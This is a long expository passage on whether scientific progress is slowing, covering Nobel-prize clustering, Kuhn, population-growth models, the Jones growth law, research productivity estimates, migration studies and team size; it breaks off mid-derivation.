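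Counts for single years, however, vary more than chance would predict. The mean is 1.2 contributions a year, and D is about 126, whereas chance would give about 79 and would exceed 101 only one time in twenty. Seven contributions date from 1932 alone, including the neutron, the positron and the first splitting of nuclei with an accelerator. The chance of seven or more in a given year is about one in 4,000, and the chance of this happening in at least one of eighty years is about 2 percent. No contributions date from 1915 through 1922, and the chance of that for a particular eight-year stretch is less than one in ten thousand. The First World War is an obvious part of the explanation, since it took many young physicists out of their laboratories.

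Problems with the dates make these results less reliable. The dates are approximate, and rounding clusters events in certain years. Some prizes have no date, including Manne Siegbahn's, for X-ray research done partly in the empty years. A few discoveries appear more than once because their discoverers have separate dates, although merging the clearest cases changes neither result. The list gives no dates for prizes after 2004, many of which honour work from the 1960s and 1970s. Adding them would raise the last two counts and make the decades look less even.

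More important than any of this, the committee gives at most one physics prize a year, for at most two separate contributions. If physicists made ten times as many breakthroughs, the Nobel count would hardly change. The even count across decades is therefore weak evidence about whether discovery kept pace with the number of physicists, though the limit on prizes is a weaker explanation for the bunching within decades.

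Economists have run more careful tests on inventions. In the 1930s, Joseph Schumpeter proposed that basic innovations, the major inventions that found new industries, arrive in clusters and drive long waves of economic growth. In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) assembled a new series of such innovations, defined clustering in several precise ways and tested each using Poisson regression. They found support for only the weakest form of clustering, in which the counts vary more than a steady random process would produce but lack the regular rhythm predicted by a theory of long waves. The yearly physics counts show much the same pattern.

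De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, did find regular cycles. They fitted a Poisson model with repeating waves to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 and found cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. However, a model with five cycles can fit many different histories, and the 213 years contain only three and a half repetitions of the longest cycle. Silverberg and Verspagen's result is the safer guide. The rate of invention changes over time, but nobody has convincingly shown that it changes in regular cycles.

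### Revolutions and sudden jumps

The best-known reason to expect bursts comes from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", in which they share a paradigm (a set of theories, methods and model solutions) and use it to solve puzzles whose answers the paradigm leads them to expect. Occasionally they find results that don't fit the paradigm. If these anomalies accumulate and scientists can't resolve them, the field enters a crisis, and some scientists build a new paradigm on different assumptions. This revolution creates new puzzles for scientists to solve as they return to normal science.

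The Poisson process assumes that discoveries are independent, but in Kuhn's account one discovery makes others possible. One example is CP violation, a slight difference in the behaviour of matter and antimatter. Experimenters discovered it by accident in 1964, and two theorists explained it in 1973 by proposing a third family of quarks. Other experimenters found those quarks in 1977 and 1995, and two large experiments fully confirmed the explanation in 2001. Chains like this should make discoveries cluster, though the clusters may be loose when each link takes decades.

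In *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, Schindler tested part of Kuhn's account on the physics prizes from 1972 to 2024. The prizes honoured 71 achievements, of which 33 were discoveries of a new thing in nature or a new property of one, and 27 were instruments or techniques. Schindler sorted the 33 discoveries by whether observation or theory came first. In 19 cases, researchers saw something unexpected and then worked out what it was. In the other 14, they observed what theory had already predicted, which Kuhn called an "occasion only for congratulation, not surprise".

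Kuhn associated revolutions with surprising discoveries, but the Nobel committee's documents describe 74 percent of the surprising discoveries as revolutionary and also half of the predicted ones. The word is common in press material, so this isn't a strict test. Still, it suggests that the line between normal and revolutionary science is less sharp than Kuhn claimed. The discovery of gravitational waves, for example, confirmed a theory from 1915 and also gave astronomers a new way to observe the universe.

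Kuhn was writing about revolutions in concepts, which may not show up in anything measurable. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about the future of AI, looked for sudden changes in technical performance. It collected several dozen long records, such as the speed of travel, the size of ships and the power of explosives, and searched them for single events that jumped ahead of the earlier trend. It measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to reach the same level. In its 2020 summary, it reported ten events that had put at least one measure more than a century ahead.

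Some of the ten jumps came directly from physics. The atomic bomb of 1945 followed the discovery of nuclear fission by less than seven years and released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. A ceramic superconductor of 1987 came a few months after the breakthrough in Zurich. But the ten also include an enormous steamship, a very long bridge and a transatlantic telegraph cable, which owed more to ambition and money than to new laws of nature. General relativity, meanwhile, produced no comparable jump in any of these records. AI Impacts was looking for jumps, so its count of ten isn't an estimate of how often they happen in technology as a whole. The cases do show that jumps happen and that they are a poor proxy for breakthroughs in understanding.

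### Why the foundations have changed so little since the 1970s

Physics as a whole has not stood still since the Standard Model. Its foundations nearly have, and physicists disagree about why.

One explanation is depletion, meaning that researchers make the easier discoveries first and leave the harder ones. The science writer John Horgan has argued since the 1990s that physics' past success has left it less to discover, and he repeats the case in Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*. In his view, recent prizes mostly reward what Kuhn called normal science, and cosmic acceleration is the only exception. Schindler's data lend this some support. Of the 24 discoveries in the study that won prizes up to 2005, 17 were surprises. Of the nine that won between 2006 and 2024, only two were surprises, cosmic acceleration and the planet found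 in 1995. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time, or rather more often after allowing for the choice of dividing year.

Schindler also found that unexpected discoveries take longer to win a prize, with a median of 20 years after the observation, compared with 7 for predicted ones. The recent shortage of surprising prizewinners therefore largely reflects what physicists discovered unexpectedly in the 1980s and 1990s, and is weaker evidence about the years since.

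Physicists have also declared their subject finished before. Albert Michelson, who later won a Nobel Prize, said in 1894 that the more important fundamental laws had all been discovered. Röntgen found X-rays the following year. Michelson's error is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that another revolution is due. The gaps in present theories are better evidence that physics is unfinished. The Standard Model doesn't include gravity, its original form wrongly gave neutrinos no mass, and it has no particle that could make up dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity holds galaxies together.

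If there is more to find, finding it may take more work. In Schindler's sample, the median time from a correct prediction to its observation was 38 years, while the median time from a surprising observation to its correct explanation was one year. Schindler's explanation is that the necessary experiments can be very hard to build, whereas ideas can come easily. IceCube is a good example. Halzen proposed the method in 1988, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026), but high-energy neutrinos are so rare that his team had to fit light sensors throughout a cubic kilometre of ice. They finished in 2011 and made the discovery soon afterwards.

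Some later discoveries were cheap, though. Andre Geim and Konstantin Novoselov first isolated graphene with adhesive tape, and the Zurich superconductors came from a small laboratory. Expensive machines can also yield less than hoped. Many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva where physicists found the Higgs boson, to produce particles beyond the Standard Model as well, but none turned up in its first ten years.

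Depletion and costly instruments are harder to tell apart as explanations than their supporters sometimes suggest. If the next layer of physics is visible only at energies a thousand times higher, one person could say that the accessible discoveries have run out and another that the accelerators are too small, and both would be describing the same situation. If someone then invented a cheap way to reach those energies, the person who blamed the accelerators would expect a new burst of discoveries, while someone who accepted Horgan's view would expect physicists mostly to confirm what they already believe.

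Other critics blame the physicists' own choices. Lee Smolin and Peter Woit each published a book in 2006 criticizing the dominance of string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings in the hope of uniting gravity and quantum mechanics. Some of the most able theorists had worked on it for decades without producing a prediction that an experiment confirmed. Since senior string theorists had a large say in hiring, young physicists with other ideas had good reason to keep quiet about them or leave.

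This may well be true of quantum gravity, but it can't explain much about physics as a whole, because string theorists are a small minority of physicists. The competing approaches haven't done better either. Loop quantum gravity, which Smolin helped to create, also has no confirmed predictions. Its supporters can answer that fewer people have worked on it, and that promising alternatives usually look weak until somebody develops them. That is reasonable, but it makes the charge almost impossible to test, because one would need to know what physicists would have found if they had worked on something else.

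The remaining possibility is that physicists have made breakthroughs they haven't yet recognized. Yian Yin, who studies scientific careers at Cornell University, calls papers that become important only decades later "sleeping beauties". Roger Penrose showed in 1965 that general relativity leads to black holes and won a share of the Nobel Prize for it in 2020. Few physicists in the 1980s would have considered the machine learning research that won in 2024 one of the main achievements of their decade.

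But the greatest discoveries of the golden age were recognized quickly. Heisenberg won the Nobel Prize for 1932 for work from 1925, and Dirac won in 1933 for work from 1928. If someone had published a theory as powerful as quantum mechanics in 1995, physicists would almost certainly be using it by now. Clues are easier to miss than finished theories. Planck introduced his quanta in 1900, and physicists took another 25 years to build quantum mechanics on them. At that pace, an equally important clue from around 2000 would only now have led to a finished theory. The obvious candidate is the accelerating expansion of the universe, which still has no accepted explanation.

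## Do more researchers produce more discoveries?

The simplest reason to expect more discoveries from more people is that everyone has some chance of thinking of something new, and an idea takes no more effort to invent when a billion people can use it than when a thousand can. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) presents a model of human history based on this reasoning. In the model, each person is equally likely to invent something whatever the size of the population, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. The model also assumes that technology limited population for most of history, because better tools and crops let the population grow until incomes fell back to the level at which births and deaths balance. Together, these assumptions imply that doubling the population doubles the percentage growth rates of both technology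 and population.

That is much faster than exponential growth, and if nothing interrupted it, population would become infinite on a specific date. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind in 1960 and concluded, presumably as a joke, that the date was Friday, 13 November 2026. When that date passed, a little over eight billion people were alive.

For most of the record, though, population grew faster as it got larger. Kremer took the figures mainly from a 1978 atlas of population history by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Each growth rate below is the yearly average up to the next date in Kremer's series.

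| Year | World population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

In Kremer's main regression, each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points faster. The fitted line passes almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and accounts for 92 percent of the variation. The line doesn't fit recent decades. It predicts that a population of eight billion would grow by more than 4 percent a year, but the actual rate is below 1 percent. Kremer expected something like this, because people with high incomes have fewer children, so better technology no longer leads to more people.

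A more serious problem is that the model's good fit depends heavily on the last few centuries. Kremer reports that population grew by an average of 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and by 0.073 percent from then until 1600, and takes this as evidence that the trend is older than the industrial revolution. Growth did speed up, but by much less than the model predicts. Averaged over the years in Kremer's table, world population was about thirteen times larger in the later period, so growth should have been about thirteen times faster, but it was only about twice as fast.

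The early population figures are also rough because there were no censuses in 4000 BC. Kremer got similar results from three other sets of estimates, though one had only five data points. Later data sets add only limited independent support. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found that Angus Maddison's series draws heavily on McEvedy and Jones for its pre-1500 figures, and that J. Bradford De Long's series uses Kremer's population figures.

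The assumption that technology limited population has held up better. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 that differed in land quality and in how early people took up farming. Countries with better land or earlier farming had denser populations, but they weren't noticeably richer.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

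Kremer's second test compares regions that were isolated from each other. Around the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island, and almost no ideas passed between them for thousands of years. If more people have more ideas, the regions with the most land should have advanced furthest by 1500, because they started with the most people.

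The regions with larger populations had more advanced technology. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering but had boomerangs and spear-throwers, which the Tasmanians lacked. The Tasmanians had even lost the bone tools their ancestors made. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the chance of the four regions that still had people ranking in exactly this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

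These odds assume that every order would otherwise be equally likely, which is doubtful. A large landmass has more people, but it also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, more climates and more neighbours to trade with. Jared Diamond later based *Guns, Germs, and Steel* on such advantages. With five regions, no statistical method can separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of having more inventors.

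The model fits the sizes of the gaps less well than their order. When Kremer set it to reproduce the Old World's population density in 1500, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimated 0.36. Matching the Old World density also required the effect of population on growth to be about six times as strong as in the regression on world population. Kremer acknowledges both discrepancies and suggests that differences in land quality and errors in the early population figures explain some of them.

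Comparing countries can't settle whether more people produce more discoveries, because ideas cross borders. Kremer's example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was richer because it could use technology from everywhere. The long historical record does count against one rival explanation, that technology speeds up its own growth and population has no effect. For that explanation to fit the record, a doubling of technology would have to make it grow eight times faster. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

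### The growth law

Those same decades also cause trouble for Kremer's simple model. If the percentage rate of progress were proportional to the number of people looking for ideas, it should have climbed steeply as research expanded, and it stayed level or fell. In the 1990s the economist Charles Jones proposed a more general law that economists still use:

growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(-β)

A is the level of technology, and its growth rate is the percentage by which it improves in a year. S is research input, such as the number of researchers. θ (theta) is a constant that covers everything else affecting how productive research is, from laboratory equipment to the quality of universities.

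The exponent λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress at that moment. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, perhaps because many of them are working on the same thing. λ can also be above 1, if researchers get more done when they have more colleagues to talk to.

The exponent β (beta), the difficulty parameter, measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. When β is 0, as in Kremer's simple case, a researcher can improve technology by the same percentage today as a century ago. When β is 1, a researcher adds the same absolute amount whatever the level of A, so the percentage improvement shrinks as A grows. When β is above 1, the absolute amount shrinks too.

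Now suppose that S grows at a constant rate n. For technology to grow at a constant rate g as well, the right-hand side of the law must stay constant. S^λ grows at the rate λn, while A^(-β) shrinks at the rate βg, so the two have to cancel:

λn - βg = 0, and therefore g = λn/β

With λ = 1, β = 3 and n = 3 percent, technology grows by 1 percent a year. Each year, 3 percent more researchers speed up progress by 3 percent, but the 1 percent improvement in technology makes further progress 3 percent harder, so the growth rate stays the same. Growth tends toward this rate because when technology improves faster, research gets harder more quickly than the number of researchers grows, which slows progress. The reverse happens when technology improves more slowly.

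θ has dropped out of the answer. A reform that made every scientist twice as productive would raise growth from 1 percent to 2 percent at first, but the gain would fade, and by a formula in Jones (2022), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, half of it would be gone in about fourteen years. Technology would stay about 26 percent above its old path, since the cube root of 2 is 1.26, but it would grow no faster than before. Doubling the number of researchers once would do exactly the same if λ is 1. And if their number stopped growing, progress would slow without ever quite stopping. Starting from 1 percent a year, it would fall to half a percent after 33 years and to a quarter of a percent after a century.

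So the law predicts the pattern that needs explaining, steady progress from exponentially growing effort. It also implies that the pattern is temporary, because the share of people who do research can't rise forever. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about a fifth of American economic growth since 1950, and that the rest came from better education, a better match of people and capital to jobs, and a rising share of people in research, all of which have limits.

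### Effort up, growth flat

Applying the law to real data requires a measure of S. Bloom and colleagues usually divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This avoids counting a pay rise as extra effort and lets them include equipment as well as people. In medicine, they count scientific papers and clinical trials instead.

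Across the whole American economy, research effort rose about 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth in total factor productivity, the measure of progress here, fell by nearly half. Research productivity, or growth per unit of research effort, therefore fell 41-fold. It has declined steadily, halving roughly every thirteen or fourteen years, so the country must double its research effort about that often just to keep growth where it is.

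The 18-fold rise in effort behind Moore's law is calculated from the research budgets of chipmakers and related firms, including Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments. With continuous compounding, an 18-fold rise between 1971 and 2014 is about 6.7 percent a year (n), and a doubling every two years is about 35 percent a year (g). If λ is 1 and progress is steady, β = n/g, or 6.7/35, which is about 0.2.

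Jones puts β at about 3 for the whole economy and at 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. For chips, β is about 0.2, so each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip raised the effort needed for the next percentage improvement by about 15 percent (2 to the power of 0.2 is 1.15). Each doubling of corn yields multiplies that effort by roughly a hundred. Chip researchers' productivity still fell quickly because they went through more than twenty doublings in the time crop researchers took to achieve about one.

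Bloom and colleagues found β above zero in nearly every area they studied, including cotton, wheat, cancer and heart disease. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews their results alongside other evidence and also finds that the effort needed for a given improvement has mostly grown.

The sign of these estimates is more reliable than their exact values. Data like these determine only the ratio of β to λ, so if λ is really 0.5, every β in the list should be half as large. The choice of input matters even more. Kremer combined modern growth with the long-run population record and estimated a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, a ratio of 0.5 instead of 3. Much of the difference arises because Kremer used total population, which was growing by about 1 percent a year, while Bloom and colleagues used research effort, which grew by more than 4 percent.

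Guzey and colleagues also question the measure of research effort used for Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues report that counting only the firms' semiconductor research reduces the rise in effort from 18-fold to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues then assume that semiconductors found twice as many uses outside computer chips, which reduces the rise in relevant effort to fourfold. They also assume that the best engineers moved into software, which eliminates the remaining rise, and that big old firms became half as good at using ideas. On these assumptions, chip ideas have become twice as easy to find.

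They don't believe this result, and offer it to show how much the 18-fold figure leaves out. It does show that, but only some of the steps correct the count of chip researchers. If half the engineers were working on solar cells, that count was too high. Less able engineers or slower employers wouldn't change the count, but would be reasons why each researcher achieved less.

### Does the unit create the decline?

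The critics' larger complaint was about measuring progress in percentages, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raises the same doubt. We can use β in the growth law to check how much this matters. If each researcher in a field adds a fixed amount, β is exactly 1. If β is below 1, research productivity falls when measured in percentages but rises when measured in absolute amounts. If β is above 1, it falls by both measures.

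Whether research productivity has fallen depends on the unit of measurement for transistors, which have a β of 0.2, but not for the American economy. At about 1.6 percent a year, total factor productivity would have tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so measuring its growth in fixed amounts instead of percentages makes the recent figures about three times higher. That reduces the fall in research productivity from 41-fold to about 13-fold.

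For the economy, the weaker point is the measure of progress, total factor productivity. Guzey and colleagues point out that it fell by about 2 percent in the United States between 1973 and 1982. Over the same years, the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's total factor productivity was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its technology had not got worse, so the statistic must reflect things other than technology, such as recessions and badly run firms. It also misses most of the value of free products such as Wikipedia.

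These are good reasons not to read the 41-fold figure as a measurement of how hard ideas are to find, but they don't explain the whole fall. If researchers had remained as productive, the effect of a 23-fold rise in effort would be hard to miss even in a poor measure of output.

### Should anyone have expected more?

On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argues that nobody should find these results surprising. He says the default assumption should be that exponentially growing effort produces constant progress, because the alternative leads to absurd conclusions. Suppose ten founders of psychology discovered ten insights worth a page each in an introductory textbook. The field now has about a hundred thousand experimental psychologists, and no one expects a hundred thousand such insights from each generation. If economic growth had kept pace with the number of researchers since 1930, it would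 have risen from 2 percent to 50 percent a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have made about $50 million in 2018. If medicine had kept pace, by about 1955 life expectancy at 65 would have been rising by a year every year, and people would have stopped dying of old age.

Alexander also compares the present with earlier periods. Ancient Greece had perhaps a thousandth as many scientists as the modern West, yet Greeks measured the Earth's circumference and developed Euclidean geometry. Elizabethan England had about 1 percent of today's English-speaking population, but there don't seem to be a hundred writers of Shakespeare's stature alive now. The number of marathons has grown from two in 1900 to more than 800, but records have not fallen any faster.

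Several of the examples in which output seems to lag behind input depend on the unit used to measure output. The 50 percent growth rate follows only if each researcher adds a fixed percentage to income. If each adds a fixed amount instead, and income starts at 100 in 1930 and grows by 2 that year, then with 25 times as many researchers by 2018 it would grow by 50 a year. Income would have reached about 1,400 by then, so its growth rate would be 3.5 percent. That fourteenfold rise isn't absurd, but it is too high, since American income per person actually rose about sevenfold.

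That change doesn't affect the medical example, which already uses fixed amounts, but a different change of unit might. The risk of death increases steeply with age, so Guzey and colleagues suggest that each extra year of life should take more ideas than the one before. They calculate that, in a unit that accounts for this, medical research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

Other examples use measures that couldn't have grown in proportion to the number of people. An introductory psychology textbook has room for a limited number of insights, however many psychologists there are. A marathon record depends only on the fastest runner, whereas even the thousandth-best discovery of the year may be useful. The Greek achievements also took several centuries, and later generations chose which of them to remember.

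The Greek case is also hard to reconcile with Kremer's data. Alexander suspects that a graph going back to Athens would show the same steady progress as the last century. But if technology limited population then, it was improving by a small fraction of a percent a year, far more slowly than it has since 1800. The growth law can fit both periods because its rate, λn/β, is constant only while n, the growth rate of research, is constant. In the ancient world, better technology slowly produced more people, and so more inventors, and n gradually rose. Constant progress is therefore reasonable to expect in a century when research grew at a constant rate, but not across all of history.

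Alexander admits that the null hypothesis doesn't explain anything by itself, but argues that only depletion can explain it. He rules out a shortage of genius because larger populations should contain more geniuses, and bad universities because the decline would have to extend across every field since Athens. His conclusion goes further than the examples allow, since they show only that input outgrew output. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* objects that such a gap doesn't reveal anything about ideas until one has examined the other explanations. The burden of knowledge or crowding would produce the same gap, and the causes could have differed from century to century.

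When Alexander made this argument at a conference, someone replied that science must then stagnate once it runs out of people to recruit. The growth law does imply this if S stops growing. Alexander answered that people have often wrongly predicted the end of a steady trend, and that AI might eventually supply the researchers. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* also warns against reading Bloom and colleagues as a forecast of decline.

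### When Soviet mathematicians came to America

Almost all of this evidence comes from trends, and nearly everything was growing during the twentieth century. A better test would add researchers to some fields and not others, for reasons unrelated to how promising the fields were. The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to such a test, because more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated in the following years, many of them to the United States. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effects in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012).

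The comparison works because the two countries had done mathematics largely separately. The Soviet authorities restricted travel and contact with foreigners, and each side developed its own specialities. Soviet mathematicians worked heavily on differential equations, for example, while Americans did relatively more in statistics. The newcomers therefore entered some American specialities in large numbers and others hardly at all. Borjas and Doran measured how much each American mathematician's earlier papers overlapped with Soviet research, and compared the careers of those with high and low overlap before and after 1992.

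After the Soviet mathematicians arrived, the Americans whose work overlapped more with theirs published less than comparable mathematicians in other specialities. They were also more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally highly cited paper. If more researchers in a field simply meant more discoveries, or if the Americans had learned a lot from the newcomers' methods, this group should have done at least as well as before. The Soviet arrivals' own papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that the arrivals had greatly enlarged the total output of American mathematics.

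It would be a mistake to base a forecast on the near-zero λ that this result seems to imply under the growth law. Universities created few new posts for the arrivals, and journals printed few extra pages, so newcomers and Americans competed for the same places. A count of papers can't rise much when the number of pages is fixed, even if the papers get better. Counting citations helps a little, but readers' attention is limited too. The émigrés had also been doing mathematics before they left, so their move raised the number of mathematicians in America but not in the world. The growth law is about the world's stock of knowledge, and a theorem adds the same amount to that stock whether it is proved in Moscow or Boston.

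An earlier migration, of Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States, had a different result. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger reported in 2014 that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Most of the gain came from people who were new to those fields. Patents don't compete for limited space as journal articles do, and a growing chemical industry could hire the people whom the émigrés attracted, while American mathematics departments in the 1990s had few jobs to offer.

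## Why does each added researcher seem to discover less?

A shortage of academic jobs and journal pages may explain why the Soviet mathematicians added so little in America. Chipmakers and seed companies don't face these shortages, but they also need more and more researchers to achieve the same percentage gain. The essay *against the burden of knowledge* compares science to a car that gets less and less out of its fuel, which could be because it is climbing a hill or because its engine is wearing out.

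In two explanations, the cause is how much people have already discovered. Depletion means that fewer easy discoveries remain, and the burden of knowledge means that each generation must learn more before it can contribute. In two others, the cause is the number of people now doing research, either because they spend so much time keeping up with each other or because the many papers they publish crowd out new ideas. In the last, the cause is the institutions that hire and fund researchers.

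Suppose nine in ten physicists, chosen at random, quit tomorrow. If depletion or the burden of knowledge is the cause, those who stayed would each discover about as much as before, because the problems would be just as hard and there would be just as much to learn. If the cause is the number of colleagues or papers, they would each discover more.

### Is the easy fruit gone?

Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022) compares the depletion of easy discoveries to an orchard, where pickers strip the low branches first and then need ladders, but argues that this comparison may mislead. People have worried about "peak oil" since the mid-twentieth century, but better drilling has kept ahead of the shrinking reserves. Musical genres also become depleted, and musicians start new ones. Progressive rock produces less original work than it did in the 1970s, but newer genres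 have made up for it.

The oil example is weaker than it looks, because depletion can make oil harder to extract without the oil running out. Drillers who need deeper wells and bigger drills to get the same amount of oil are much like chipmakers who need more engineers to get the same percentage gain. According to Sobkowicz's *Below the Surface* (2026), Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that each further advance in science would cost exponentially more, even though plenty remained to be found.

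The musical example is better because it allows for easy discoveries to run out within a field while researchers as a whole find more by opening new fields. But the 41-fold fall in American research productivity covers the whole economy, including industries such as computing that barely existed in the 1930s. If new fields offer easy discoveries, either they haven't opened fast enough to keep average productivity up, or too few researchers have moved into them.

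The main problem with the depletion explanation is that nobody can measure how hard a discovery is before someone makes it. Its supporters mostly infer the difficulty from the same fall in output they want to explain. The other explanations concern observable things, such as how long researchers train and what they read.

### The longer climb to the frontier

People are born knowing nothing and learn slowly. As knowledge accumulates, inventors must study longer or master a narrower part of the subject, and people with narrow expertise need partners. The economist Benjamin Jones gives the example of the microprocessor in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008). Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor worked out its architecture but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, and Federico Faggin did.

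Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth law) looked for signs of longer training, narrower expertise and bigger teams in American patents, and found all three. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999. Among about 56,000 inventors whose birth dates Jones got from a public website, the age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. These inventors weren't a random sample, but correcting for the known differences changed the result little. To measure specialization, Jones checked how often people who invented alone switched to a different technical class in their next patent. By this measure, specialization rose by about 6 percent per decade.

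The average age at first patent was 29 in 31 of 36 technical categories, although the theory would seem to predict that inventors start later in fields with more to learn. Jones argues that this is because people choose their field. Few would enter one that demanded ten extra years of study for the same income, so the length of training evens out, and people in deeper fields learn a smaller part and form larger teams. Consistent with this, drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Teams were also larger, and inventors switched fields less often, where a patent rested on a longer chain of earlier ones. Depletion gives no obvious reason to expect this pattern.

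However, the measured changes are small next to the decline they are supposed to explain. An inventor who starts 0.66 years later loses about 2 percent of a 35-year career. Because teams grew, each inventor accounted for about a quarter less of a patent in 1999 than in 1975. If American research productivity halved every thirteen or fourteen years, it fell by around 70 percent over the same period. Narrower expertise may also have made the patents smaller advances, but Jones's data can't show that. Economic growth figures can't settle the matter either, because in Jones's model the burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as depletion.

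More recent evidence is mixed. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) examined about 48,000 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by 37 percent and individual papers covered a slightly narrower range of topics, as the burden of knowledge would predict. But the recent work of established researchers in the sample covered at least as wide a range as before. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* also counts against the idea that researchers are simply becoming narrower.

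Researchers do benefit from specializing. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that when researchers became more specialized by one standard deviation, their papers received about 26 percent more citations. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that work does worse when researchers move away from their earlier subjects, across fields and career stages. Outsiders may do worse work because they know less, or they may do equally good work that insiders overlook. The penalty therefore fits the institutional explanation about as well as it fits the burden of knowledge.

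### Do bigger teams discover less?

If researchers have to work in teams because no one can learn enough alone, teamwork may also have drawbacks. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), the preprint of a 2019 *Nature* paper, Wu, Wang and Evans studied more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent by disruption. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, while large teams tended to follow up recent successes.

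Some of the difference between small and large teams comes from what they study, since one person can't run a giant experiment. But nearly two thirds of it remained when Wu, Wang and Evans compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different sizes and controlled for topic.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie argued that larger teams appear less disruptive because of the same flaw that distorts the disruption index over time. Larger teams cite more references, and longer reference lists lower a paper's score. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until teams of every size had lists of similar length, larger teams scored as more disruptive. They got the same result from a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores.

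Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). Their main example is a Nobel-winning paper from 1995 that reported making a Bose–Einstein condensate from sodium, soon after another team had made one from rubidium. The sodium paper extended the earlier discovery and scores -0.55 on the original index, but it scores +0.61 on the new one because obscure references count as much as the famous rubidium paper. The comparison with a reference is negative only if that reference has more than half as many citations as the paper, so a long list of little-known references pulls a famous paper's average towards 1. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 have negative scores on the original index, and 106 of those have positive scores on the new one.

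This is a serious flaw in the new index, but the test with deleted references used the old index, so the flaw doesn't affect that test. Lin and colleagues compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that larger teams still wrote more papers with very low scores. That supports the claim that large teams consolidate, but it doesn't show that they write fewer highly disruptive papers, so the claim about small teams remains in doubt.

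Scores per paper don't measure how much each researcher discovers. If a team of five is as likely as a solo author to write a hit paper, it takes five people to get the same chance of a hit, though each may have spent less time on the paper.

### The work of keeping up

Output per researcher can fall even if no problem gets harder and anyone can learn everything in an instant. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, show this with a model in which knowledge is a ladder and each of N researchers stands on some rung. At random moments, on average once per unit of time, each researcher either innovates, which moves them up one rung, or tries to catch up by copying a colleague who stands higher.

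In one version, everyone knows who is ahead. The researchers on the highest occupied rung (the front) innovate, and everyone else copies them. We can work out how fast the front moves by starting when one researcher has just reached a new rung.

1. The next researcher to act is equally likely to be any of the N. If it is the leader, the front moves up. If it is anyone else, that person copies the leader, and there are now two at the front.
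2. After n - 1 actions that haven't moved the front, n researchers stand there. The chance that the next action doesn't move it either is 1 - n/N. The chance that the front still hasn't moved after n actions is therefore r(n) = (1 - 1/N) × (1 - 2/N) × ... × (1 - n/N).
3. For large N, each factor 1 - i/N is close to e^(-i/N). Since the numbers from 1 to n add up to about n²/2, r(n) is close to e^(-n²/2N).
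4. The average number of actions before the front moves is the sum of r(n) over all n from zero up. Replacing the sum with an integral gives √(πN/2).
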